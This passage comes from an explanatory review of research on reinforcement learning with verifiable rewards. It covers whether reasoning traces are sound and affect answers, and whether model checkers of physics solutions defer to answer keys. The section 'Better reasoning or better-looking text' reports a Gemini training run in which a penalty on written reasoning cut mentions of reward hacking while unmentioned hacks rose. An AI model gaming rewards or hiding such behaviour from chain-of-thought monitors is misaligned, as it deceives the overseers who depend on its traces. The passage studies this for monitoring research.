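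Requiring at least six accepted traces per problem would guard against a few mistakes by the judge. The RLVR model would then be credited with 36 problems instead of 46, and the base model with 19 instead of 24. A few false acceptances therefore don't explain the RLVR model's lead, though a judge that regularly missed that model's typical errors could still have inflated it.

CoT-Pass@K also differs less from Pass@K for newer models. Taşaltı and colleagues compared the two on four sets of contest problems with K = 64. On average, CoT-Pass@K was 19.7 points lower for Qwen2.5 models but only 4.1 points lower for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The newer models may reason better, or their errors may be harder for a judge to see. They also tend to reach the right answer in dozens of attempts at each problem they solve, and CoT-Pass@K counts the problem as solved if the judge accepts the reasoning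 in just one of those attempts.

### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues' theorem explains how GRPO could favour sound traces without ever checking them. For one question, let p be the share of the model's traces that are sound. Let α be the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, and β the chance that a flawed one does. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean reward in a large group is close to

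μ = pα + (1 − p)β

and the standard deviation is close to σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). A sound trace earns α on average, which makes its expected advantage (α − μ)/σ. For a flawed trace it is (β − μ)/σ. Substituting for μ gives

sound trace: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

flawed trace: −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so GRPO makes sound traces more likely on average and p should rise.

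Suppose 30% of traces are sound. If 90% of sound traces and 20% of flawed ones reach the right answer, the mean reward μ is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41 and the standard deviation σ is about 0.49. The expected advantage is then +1.00 for a sound trace and −0.43 for a flawed one.

No individual trace receives these averages. GRPO gives every right answer +1.20 and every wrong one −0.83, whatever the reasoning. Flawed traces average below zero because 80% of them end in wrong answers. The 20% that reach right answers still get +1.20, and they make up about a third of the traces that GRPO reinforces in this example.

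### Where the argument breaks down

If α equals β, both expected advantages are zero, and if β is greater, the signs reverse. β could exceed α if a model remembers an answer but can't reliably finish a derivation. For example, if 70% of flawed traces end correctly, while sound ones are long and only 60% reach an answer before the token limit, then with p still at 0.3, sound traces have an expected advantage of −0.15 and flawed ones +0.06. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a base model's biases and false beliefs can break their assumption. They suspect this caused the poor readability and mixed languages of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces.

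The theorem also treats all flawed traces as one class, but GRPO on average reinforces any individual method whose success rate on the question is above μ, even if α is well above β. In the first example, a flawed method would need to work only 42% of the time. The symmetry shortcut that o4-mini used on IneqMath would succeed often enough on many problems. As the model improves, μ rises and GRPO starts to discourage weaker shortcuts, but it never discourages one that always gives the right answer.

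A model also has to produce sound traces before GRPO can reinforce them. If 1% of its traces on a question are sound, a group of eight contains at least one only about 8% of the time.

Late in training, groups in which every answer is correct become common, and these groups give no learning signal. If a model answers a question correctly 98% of the time, all the answers in a group of sixteen will be correct 72% of the time.

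Wen and colleagues saw this when they repeated the DAPO training. Early on, the 8B judge began to accept a larger share of the traces with right answers. After 400 steps, the model was answering most of the training questions correctly nearly every time, but on the median question of this kind, the judge accepted only about 70% of the right-answer traces. Some of the rejections may be false alarms, since the same judge rejected about 10% of the undamaged solutions in the later audit. If the reasoning in the others is flawed, further training on those answers can do almost nothing to correct it.

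A pass-or-fail verdict can still hide some progress. Wen and colleagues trained new copies of the base model on traces from different stages of RLVR. Traces from the RLVR model raised accuracy substantially even when the judge had rejected them, while the base model's traces helped only a little. The judge gpt-oss-120b also found fewer errors of every type in the RLVR model's traces with correct answers.

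### Coherent steps and valid solutions

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues also looked for errors in traces before and after RLVR in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with GRPO. GPT-4o then translated each response into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties, and labelled any false premises, misapplied rules, arithmetic mistakes or formatting errors. A trace with none of these errors counted as coherent. The researchers distinguish coherence from validity, which requires the whole solution to be logically sound. They had no practical way to verify validity.

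On problems that the RLVR model solved and the base model failed, about 85% of the RLVR model's solutions were coherent. The base model necessarily scored 0% on these problems, because the measure counts a trace as coherent only if its answer is right. The comparison is more useful on problems that both models solved, where Samineni and colleagues report a consistent improvement, with up to 96% coherent after RLVR.

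The labels are weak evidence. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on only 57.8% of a test set in which half the responses had no errors, so a judge that always answered "no error" would have scored 50%. The study provides some evidence that RLVR improves traces, but little information about how many are sound.

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) found a similar improvement in larger models, with o4-mini as the judge. On problems about cause and effect, RLVR generally reduced errors in derivation, copying and arithmetic more than fine-tuning on written solutions did. A trace with fewer errors may not have more influence on the answer, and Yu and colleagues found that RLVR can raise accuracy without increasing that influence.

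### Problems on which the reasoning stays poor

The theorem predicts that p will rise on each question that meets its assumptions. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found many questions on which p apparently doesn't rise. They looked at hard questions, which a model initially solved in fewer than 10% of attempts, and trained each model three times. They called a question unlearnable if the model found the right answer at least once during training but still solved it in fewer than 10% of attempts at the end.

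| Outcome | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 25.6% | 14.2% | 31.6% |
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| No right answer in at least one run | 23.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% |

The percentages are shares of the hard problems. They don't add up to 100% because the first two rows include only problems that fell into the same group in all three runs.

GPT-5-mini scored the reasoning behind right answers from 0 to 5. Qwen2.5-0.5B's scores started lower on unlearnable problems than on the ones it later learned, and the gap widened during training. One unlearnable problem asks for the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are not negative. The region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4, so its volume is 32. Qwen described it as a flat square with two corners at negative coordinates and an area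 of 256. It then multiplied by 1/8 for no valid reason and got 32.

In the theorem's terms, p may be close to zero on such problems, which leaves GRPO with lucky answers and hardly any sound traces to reinforce. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the small model still failed to learn these problems after Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on correct responses from a model with 7 billion parameters. Repeating right answers from earlier in training, using larger groups and starting with easier problems also failed. Adding similar problems and subproblems written by GPT-5 brought slight gains, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

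They think the cause lies in how the model represents these problems. The parameter changes that would make a right answer more likely on an unlearnable problem had little in common with those for other problems, so progress on those didn't carry over. Further training on a large body of text before RLVR made the changes for hard problems more alike, but the study doesn't show that the unlearnable problems then became learnable. Its largest model had only 3 billion parameters, and larger models may have fewer unlearnable problems.

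## Does the written reasoning affect the answer?

A trace passes CoT-Pass@K if a judge finds no error in it, but even an error-free trace may not influence the answer. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the trace and see whether the answer changes.

In April 2026, Yu and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, applied two measures to models before and after RLVR. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on the trace, and sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether the trace leads another reader to a definite answer.

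### Cutting the trace short

To compute CIR, the researchers let the model write its trace and its answer y as usual. They then keep only the first token of the trace, force the model to answer at once, and record the probability p₁ that it gives to y. They repeat this with the first two tokens, the first three and so on, up to the full trace of T tokens. The answer y is whatever the model said, right or wrong. The score is

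CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has only two outcomes, "y" and "anything else". With m as the average of p and q,

JS(p, q) = ½ [p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))] + ½ [q ln(q/m) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − m))]

This is zero when p and q are equal. With natural logarithms, it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

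In a four-token trace, a model might give its answer a probability of 0.2 after each of the first three tokens and 0.9 after the fourth. CIR averages the divergence between each probability and the final one. The divergence between 0.2 and 0.9 is about 0.275, so CIR is (0.275 + 0.275 + 0.275 + 0)/4, or about 0.21. If the probabilities are instead 0.88, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.90, CIR is below 0.001. In this second case, the model was almost as sure of its answer after one token as after the whole trace.

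Yu and colleagues interpret a CIR near zero as a sign that the model's answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning began. That seems right, but it doesn't make the trace a false account. Someone who knows that 6 × 8 = 48 can also work it out by adding, and the working would be genuine even though the answer didn't depend on it.

The score also depends on when the answer becomes likely. If the four probabilities are 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the jump is as large as before, but CIR is only 0.07. With the same two probabilities, a model that solves a problem in the first fifth of its trace and spends the rest checking the result would score about 0.06, even though the first fifth was essential. CIR could therefore understate the importance of long traces that are mostly double-checking.

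A high CIR doesn't establish full faithfulness either. Suppose a model tends to favour the first option in a list, so it writes down only the arguments for that option. Those arguments may raise the probability of its answer, which gives a high CIR, but the trace leaves out the bias that led the model to choose them.

### Reading the trace without the question

SR is the measure of recoverability introduced earlier, which compares a second model's answers with and without the question. The second model is GPT-4o mini. Its instructions are to follow the trace exactly, use no outside knowledge and report that it found no answer if the trace doesn't lead to one. If q is the question, t′ is the trace without any exact copy of the answer, and ŷ is the second model's reply,

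SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

The score for a task is the average over many traces. In the pencil problem, "multiply, then adjust for sales and returns" would probably get 0, since a reader needs the question to know what to multiply. A trace with all the numbers would get 1.

Several bad traces would also count as sufficient. If a model writes 6 × 8 = 46 and then 46 − 20 = 28, the two errors cancel and both replies should be 33. If it writes 46, 26 and 31 but answers 33 from memory, both replies should be 31. That trace still counts as sufficient because the formula compares the two replies with each other, not with the model's own answer. Two replies of "no answer found" would also agree under the formula as written, though the very low scores for vague traces suggest that this seldom happened.

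Yu and colleagues note that a low SR is more informative, but it can also occur when the second model fails to follow a clear trace. They repeated the measurement with GPT-4.1 mini and got nearly the same results (correlation 0.97). However, GPT-4.1 mini and the original second model are both small OpenAI models, so they may fail on the same traces.

### Results on forty tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 tasks with programs that score the answers. The chosen tasks included geometry, letter counting, small sudokus and matrix manipulation. The researchers picked tasks on which the model had some initial success but room to improve. They trained it on 20,000 examples of each task, using GRPO and an outcome reward.

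CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. Each held steady or rose on the rest, so RLVR's effect on the trace is hard to predict from the improvement in accuracy, and the results don't show that RLVR generally makes a model ignore its trace. At the end of training, CIR was under 0.1 on 18 tasks.

CIR and SR both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. If the model already wrote useful traces for a task at the start, it also tended to write useful ones at the end. The rank correlation between initial and final scores was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

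On futoshiki, a number puzzle similar to sudoku, one trained model's entire trace was "reasoning process here", the placeholder its prompt used to show where the reasoning should go. An outcome reward does not discourage this.

The most convincing evidence that low scores matter is that they occurred on tasks where learning to write a trace had brought no gain in accuracy. The researchers trained other copies of the model to answer immediately, without reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning model had ended with both CIR and SR below 0.15, these copies did about as well, and were 5 points more accurate on average. Where at least one of the scores was high, the reasoning model was 18 points more accurate.

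Many of these tasks differ from the contest problems on which Wen and colleagues found sounder traces after RLVR. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. A small model can perhaps learn to rotate a matrix internally, but it needs to write down intermediate results on a hard maths problem.

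The models in the study had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and could write at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning. In the largest one, SR generally rose during training, although CIR still ended near zero on some tasks. It's hard to say what this implies for the best current models. They can probably solve more problems without written reasoning, which would lower CIR on easy questions. But they also work on problems that take many thousands of tokens, where skipping the reasoning is much less likely to succeed.

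### Teaching the model to write useful traces

The traces may have been poor because the model rarely produced a good one for GRPO to reinforce. Yu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks where both scores had ended near zero. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to write solutions as if it were teaching a student, and trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate them before RLVR began. They left the final answers out of this first stage so that the model would learn how to work on the task without being told the results.

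| Example traces before RLVR | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Two to eight examples were enough to stop the collapse. Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without the examples and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets. On a matrix task, the model had previously restated the instructions in general terms, but after training on 64 examples and then RLVR, it wrote out the matrix after each operation.

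The gain in accuracy makes this remedy attractive but the result harder to interpret. The example traces contain methods for solving the tasks as well as a clear writing style, so some of the improvement in CIR may come from the model having learned a method that needs written steps.

### Adding CIR or SR to the reward

The second remedy needs no examples from a stronger model. Yu and colleagues added one of their measures to the outcome reward during RLVR:

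reward = outcome reward + α · SR, or reward = outcome reward + β · CIR

To save computing, they calculated CIR at ten points along the trace instead of at every token. The best results came with α and β equal to 1. A group of four responses shows what the SR term does to the advantages in GRPO:

| Response | Outcome reward | SR | Advantage, outcome reward only | Advantage with SR added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
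| Right answer, sufficient trace | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1.41 |
| Right answer, vague trace | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, sufficient trace | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, vague trace | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.41 |

A right answer after a vague trace is no longer reinforced here, but the drawback is that training also stops discouraging a wrong answer after a clear trace. With α above 1, the clear trace with the wrong answer would get the higher advantage of the two.

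In the experiments, final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary RLVR, while CIR and SR both rose. In three further runs with the CIR reward, accuracy again ended at about the same level, though it improved more slowly at first. The researchers didn't repeat the SR runs because of the cost of calling the second model. Neither reward reliably helped on tasks where the model started with almost no right answers, since a reward for clarity carries no information about how to solve the problem.

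The two rewards also don't directly address flawed traces that reach correct answers. The pencil trace with two cancelling errors has the right answer and is sufficient, so it would get the full reward of 2, the same as a sound trace.

### Better reasoning or better-looking text

A reward on the trace can change what a model writes without changing how it reaches its answer. The LessWrong post *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* gives the example of a model trained not to admit in its chain of thought that it is lying. The model might keep lying and only stop admitting it, which would make the trace less useful for catching lies than it was before the training.

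The CIR and SR rewards can have versions of this problem. A model could earn the SR reward by choosing an answer first and then writing a clean derivation of it. It could also copy the question into its trace, which would make the second model's two tasks nearly identical. CIR is harder to raise with decorative text, because a trace that the model ignores leaves its probabilities unchanged. But CIR, unlike SR, doesn't remove the answer from the trace, so a model could raise its score by writing filler that makes an early answer unlikely and then stating the answer at the end.

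Yu and colleagues have some evidence that this isn't what happened. They tested for copying with a stricter version of SR that also removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. Training on one measure also generally raised the other, whereas filler followed by an answer would raise only CIR, and a tidy derivation of an answer chosen in advance would raise only SR. In checks by GPT-4o mini, the traces contained concrete steps and explicit calculations more often than before training. All of this evidence comes from fairly short training runs on small models, which may not have had the time or ability to find subtler ways to earn the reward.

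Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the developers didn't intend. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up reward hacking or by no longer writing about it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. Meanwhile, features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

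If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. A careful reader of the traces would have done better, since almost two-thirds of the hacks were still mentioned there.

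Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, presumably to whatever applied the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the pressure on the text probably caused the decline, not RLVR in general. Both pieces of evidence are limited in scope, though, because the affected run was small and not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa say the episode illustrates why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

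Even if developers never reward or penalize the trace directly, training may still affect it. *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* mentions a user who got Gemini 2.5 to reason in kaomoji, faces made of typed characters. If a model can follow instructions about how to think, the abilities that developers train through its answers also partly control its reasoning text. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all other current models on CoTControl, a benchmark for this kind of control. When a model can alter its trace on request, the trace's appearance can change without a matching change in the answer, though this doesn't mean that the model is hiding anything.

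### Rewarding claims that a program can check

The Google penalty targeted what the model revealed about its behaviour. With a reward for true intermediate results, by contrast, the model can't earn credit for a false statement by phrasing it well. The side effects of this reward depend on how the developers count the true statements.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared several such rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, which includes worked solutions. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the worked solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the solution. They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test questions but trace quality on only 45.

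| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces, out of 45 | Average deviation from the reference length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 18 | 3.64 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 10 | 6.49 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 27 | 3.49 |

The process reward alone gave the best accuracy but the worst traces. The model wrote long chains that repeated steps or contradicted themselves, even though many of the individual calculations were correct. According to the paper's abstract, this model produced more valid steps, but the paper's own results contradict this. Putting a small weight on the final answer seems to have prevented most of these problems, and it lowered accuracy by less than three points.

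These figures need caution. The difference between 10 and 18 valid traces could easily be chance, though the difference between 10 and 27 is unlikely to be. Oddly, the model trained only on the process reward had the smallest share of steps matching the worked solutions, 64% compared with 77% for the outcome-only model, even though its reward measured almost exactly that share. The effect of mixing the rewards also wasn't smooth. With 10% process and 90% outcome reward, accuracy was 49.3%, lower than with no process reward.

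Verifiable process supervision, a method from May 2026, makes a model's intermediate claims easier to check. Its developers first fine-tune the model to write its reasoning in a fixed structure, so that a program can extract each claim. During reinforcement learning, the program compares the claims with a trusted source and rewards accuracy in both the claims and the final answer. The method gives more weight to whichever kind of claim currently has the largest errors, which keeps the model from earning most of its reward from the easy parts.

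The main tests used chess, where an engine can supply reference values to check claims such as a model's estimate of a player's chance of winning after a move. Training on the final move alone improved the moves but made the reasoning worse. The error in the estimated chances of winning rose by up to 112%, and the internal consistency of the traces fell by up to 69%. With rewards on the claims, the moves were as good as before, the estimation error fell by up to 30%, and the traces became almost fully consistent. The developers saw the same pattern in maths, where rewarding only the final answer raised accuracy but made the arithmetic in individual steps less reliable.

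That last result conflicts with Wen and colleagues' finding that RLVR makes traces sounder. The difference may come from the models, the problems or how each study counts errors. The method itself works only where a program can look up or calculate the right value for each claim. A chess engine can do this for a position, but no such reference exists for most steps of an original proof. Even true claims may not affect the answer. A model could estimate every position correctly and still choose its move some other way, and detecting that would require intervening on the trace, for example with the cuts used to calculate CIR.

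## Physics solutions: does knowing the answer help a checker?

When a program can't check each step of a trace, a person or a model has to read it. Researchers who test such checkers usually have the correct final answers and often show them to the checker. Yeadon and colleagues, most of them physicists at Durham University, asked whether seeing the answer makes a model better at finding errors in reasoning or mainly helps it notice wrong answers.

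GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote solutions in numbered steps to 79 physics questions, which gave 237 traces. The researchers planted no errors in the traces. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts. The researchers kept only text questions that needed several steps of reasoning and an exact answer rather than a multiple-choice one.

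### Labelling the traces

Each trace needed two labels: whether the final answer was right, and which step, if any, contained the first false statement. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces, and two models separately debated all 237. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed labels, GPT-5.5 argued against them and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also labelled each trace independently, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing the whole exchange. Where the physicists and the models disagreed, the lead author decided without knowing which side had proposed which label. GPT-5.5 had written a third of the solutions, so it was judging its own work on those.

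The result was 130 traces with a right answer and no error, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 with a right answer and at least one error.

These labels were hard to make. In a pilot, six annotators read the same 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step. Counting neighbouring steps as agreement raised the second figure to 64.3%. In the main study, the physicists and the debating models agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a trace that both had labelled contained an error. When both named a step, it was the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choices.

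Mathematicians have similar trouble. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level training to mark the first error in solutions to maths problems. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined them until three agreed. The researchers discarded the solutions on which no three agreed, about 30% of the total. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three experts had all agreed on 66.7% for school word problems, but only 47.8% for the hardest competition problems. Among the sound solutions, they had all agreed on 80% to 96%.

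The 24 flawed traces with right answers matter most for Yeadon and colleagues' question, but they also have the least certain labels. The lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of these 24 traces, but for only 26 of the other 213. The labellers also had access to the reference answers, which may have made them less suspicious of traces that reached those answers. If so, the true number of flawed traces with right answers is above 24.

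### How often a right answer came with an error

The 24 traces are 16% of the 154 with right answers. With a sample this size, the underlying rate for these models and questions could easily be anywhere from 11% to 22%.

Most of the errors did little harm. Eight were in an approach the model abandoned or a statement it later corrected. Seven were in side remarks that the answer didn't need, and seven were numerical or algebraic mistakes that happened not to change the result. Only two traces, or 1.3% of those with right answers, had a broken argument for the answer itself.

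One of these two traces answered a question about how a mute affects three quantities in a violin, including a resonance frequency. The model said the frequency would go down because the amplitude would fall, but the amplitude was a different one of the three quantities. The frequency does go down, but the reason is that the mute adds mass. In the other trace, the model had to count the values in a spectrum that lie below 14. It argued that every non-zero value occurs exactly twice, and counted zero and one such pair. The two non-zero values are about 11.79 and 11.85, so the argument is false, but both are below 14 and the count of three is right.

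The 16% rate is much lower than the 51.8% that *ProcessBench* found for Olympiad-level maths. But *ProcessBench* used open models from 2024 and earlier, and its rate rose steeply with difficulty, from 3.5% on school word problems to 18.8% on the MATH competition problems and 32.2% or more on two harder collections. It also counts a missing justification as an error, which Yeadon and colleagues don't. The difference between 51.8% and 16% therefore doesn't measure how much models have improved.

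In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested the same three models, among others, on hard problems in maths, physics and chemistry. They looked for solutions in which a shortcut replaces the essential step, such as recalling a likely answer and checking only that it fits some of the conditions. Their detector, a vote among other language models, found shortcuts behind 21.0% of GPT-5.5's right answers, 21.2% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. In a separate experiment with three strong models, the rate in physics was only 5.2%.

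A shortcut in this sense can be logically sound. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimates their size from the product's sixth root, tests nearby odd numbers and finds six primes that multiply to the product. A whole number has only one prime factorisation, so these primes must be the correct answer, even though the model avoided the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

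Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, because the detector missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean solutions. But they deliberately filled the expert-labelled sample with suspicious solutions. Where shortcuts are rarer, false alarms can outnumber misses. If 10% of right answers came from shortcuts, a detector with these error rates would flag about 21% of them all. False alarms are probably rarer outside that sample, since the detector flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems. Even so, the true rates could be lower than the published ones.

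When these models answer a hard physics question correctly, their traces fairly often contain a false statement, but the argument supporting the answer seldom fails.

### Checking with and without the answer

Eight models, ranging from the small Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, checked the traces. They had to say whether a trace contained an error and, if so, name the first false step. Yeadon and colleagues varied what the checkers knew:

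- **No answer:** the checker saw only the question and the trace.
- **Unverified answer:** it also saw the correct answer, described as a proposal that might be wrong.
- **Certified answer:** it saw the same answer, described as known to be correct, with a warning that a right answer can follow a false step.
- **Answer revealed later:** it saw its own verdict from the first condition, then the certified answer, and could change its mind.

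Average balanced accuracy was 0.637 when models had no answer, 0.712 with an unverified answer and 0.796 with a certified one. Revealing the answer later gave 0.783. On these averages alone, a trusted answer appears to make models much better at checking reasoning.

The results look different when counted by group. The table below shows approximately how many traces an average checker judged correctly, calculated from the published rates.

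| Traces | No answer | Certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, flagged (of 83) | 53.7 | 79.0 |
| Right answer but flawed, flagged (of 24) | 12.5 | 10.5 |
| All flawed traces, flagged (of 107) | 66.2 | 89.5 |
| Sound traces, passed (of 130) | 85.2 | 98.4 |

Detection rose from about 65% to 95% on the wrong-answer traces, a gain of 29.9 percentage points according to Yeadon and colleagues. On the flawed traces with right answers, it fell from about 52% to 44%. The 95% interval for this change runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so the fall may be due to chance, but a large improvement is unlikely. The average mostly reflects the wrong-answer traces because they outnumber the others by more than three to one.

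The improvement on sound traces similarly arises because a checker that sees a matching answer is more likely to pass the trace, which is correct for the 130 sound traces but wrong for the 24 flawed ones. Across these 154 traces with right answers, average balanced accuracy rose only from 0.586 to 0.597. CoT-Pass@K relies on a judge to separate sound traces from flawed ones when the answer is right.

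A checker can reasonably be less suspicious when the answer is right. In this collection, 45% of all traces were flawed, but only 16% of those with right answers were. But knowing how common errors are doesn't help the checker find the error in a particular trace.

A program that reads no reasoning and flags every trace whose answer differs from the certified one has a balanced accuracy of 0.888, well above the checkers' average of 0.796. It catches all 83 wrong-answer traces and raises no false alarms, but it misses all 24 flawed traces with correct answers. Checkers that differed greatly in skill also caught similar shares of the wrong-answer traces when given the certified answer. Without it, Qwen3-32B had a balanced accuracy of 0.528, barely better than guessing, and Fable 5 had 0.844. With it, they caught 96.2% and 98.8% of the wrong-answer traces, respectively.

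Individual verdicts show the same pattern when checkers see the answer only after giving a first verdict. After seeing it, they flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces they had first passed, but only 18.0% of the flawed traces with right answers. They also withdrew some correct flags. Because models sometimes change a verdict just because they are asked again, the researchers subtracted the changes seen in a control without the answer. After this subtraction, the withdrawal rate was 41 percentage points on sound traces and 19 on flawed traces with right answers.

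A checker would be most useful on the two traces with broken arguments. The eight checkers flagged these traces in 14 of 16 readings when given no answer and in 9 of 16 when given a certified answer. Two traces are far too few to establish a decline, but there is no sign that the answer helped.

### Finding the right step

Knowing the answer helped checkers somewhat in locating errors. They correctly identified the first false step in 26.1% of flawed traces without the answer, 37.9% with it, and 41.8% when they saw it after giving a first verdict. Much of the increase from 26.1% to 37.9% came from flagging more traces. When checkers flagged a flawed trace, they named the right step about 42% of the time with no answer and 45% with a certified one.

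The share of flawed traces in which checkers flagged a step after the first error also rose, from 20.9% to 34.7%, while the share in which they flagged a step before it fell slightly. A checker that works backwards from a wrong conclusion would tend to stop before reaching the first error, which would produce this pattern, but the experiment can't show that this is what happened.

Uncertain labels explain part of the low scores. On 19 traces where the physicists and the debating models both picked the same step as the final label, checkers found that step 38.2% of the time when given no answer and 63.2% when given a certified one. These traces probably contain the clearest errors in the collection, so the higher figures don't apply to the other traces.

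Work on other material also suggests that knowing the answer is of limited use for checking steps. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, tested four fairly small models with and without the correct answer on PRMBench, a benchmark for finding faulty steps. Across three kinds of fault, eleven of the twelve comparisons showed no significant difference, and the effect in the twelfth was negligible. *LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek into the solution* (2025) gave models a full worked solution while they looked for the first wrong step in attempts at maths problems.

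An answer key is very useful for grading final answers. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested this on questions about perovskite solar cells. Without the key, the judge Qwen3-14B accepted 45.7% of wrong answers, and its verdicts agreed with the true labels barely more than expected by chance.

### Certifying the wrong answer

Traces with right and wrong answers may differ in other ways, such as how obvious their errors are. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with seven of the eight checkers. They left each trace unchanged and swapped only the certified answer.

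Suppose a trace for the pencil problem multiplies 6 by 8, gets 46 and ends with 31 pencils instead of 33. If the researchers tell the checker that the correct answer is 33, the mismatch shows that there is an error somewhere. If they instead say that 31 is correct, the trace still contains the false multiplication, but its final answer matches the one the checker was given.

For 82 of the wrong-answer traces, checkers were told that the trace's own wrong answer was correct. The share they flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer. Strong checkers were no less susceptible. Fable 5 flagged 83% of these traces with no answer, about 98% with the true answer and 19% with the false one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 84%, 99% and 27%.

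The false certificate also made checkers miss errors they could otherwise find. In 177 cases, a checker had correctly identified the faulty step when it saw no answer. Checkers passed 2 of these traces when given the true answer and 98 when given the false one.

The researchers also tried the reverse, taking 50 sound traces and telling the checkers that a wrong answer from another model to the same question was correct. The share of traces flagged rose by 58.0 percentage points. In 199 cases, a checker flagged a trace that it had passed when given the true answer, and in 165 of these it objected to an intermediate step instead of the conclusion. A developer could easily mistake such a specific objection for the result of careful checking. A few of the objections may be valid, since the labels could have missed an error, but that can't explain why the same checkers passed the same traces when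 given the true answer.

The prompt stated that the answer was known to be correct, so it was partly reasonable for the checkers to rely on it. But an evaluator who sees only the verdicts can't tell whether a checker relied on the answer or checked the physics independently.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found a similar effect in marking. Five models marked answers to 1,151 school and university physics questions. Their averaged marks differed from the human marks by 12.7% of the available marks without a reference solution and by 8.3% with one. When the researchers corrupted the solution, for example by reversing a sign or changing a number by a factor of ten, the difference rose to 31.6%. The models still ranked better answers above worse ones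 fairly well, so they were still assessing the work to some extent.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the reference answers in four question-answering datasets and found that judges often didn't follow the new answer when it conflicted with what they knew. That may be because a judge can recall the answer to a factual question but has to work out the answer to a hard physics problem. A judge that follows the reference copies any mistakes in it, but one that ignores it may introduce its own.

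### When the answer key is wrong

False certificates also occur by accident. Yeadon and colleagues found that 16 of the 99 HLE questions they reviewed closely had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. They used corrected answers for 14 of the 79 questions in the main study. With the original reference answers, the checkers would have seen a false certificate on 42 of the 237 traces.

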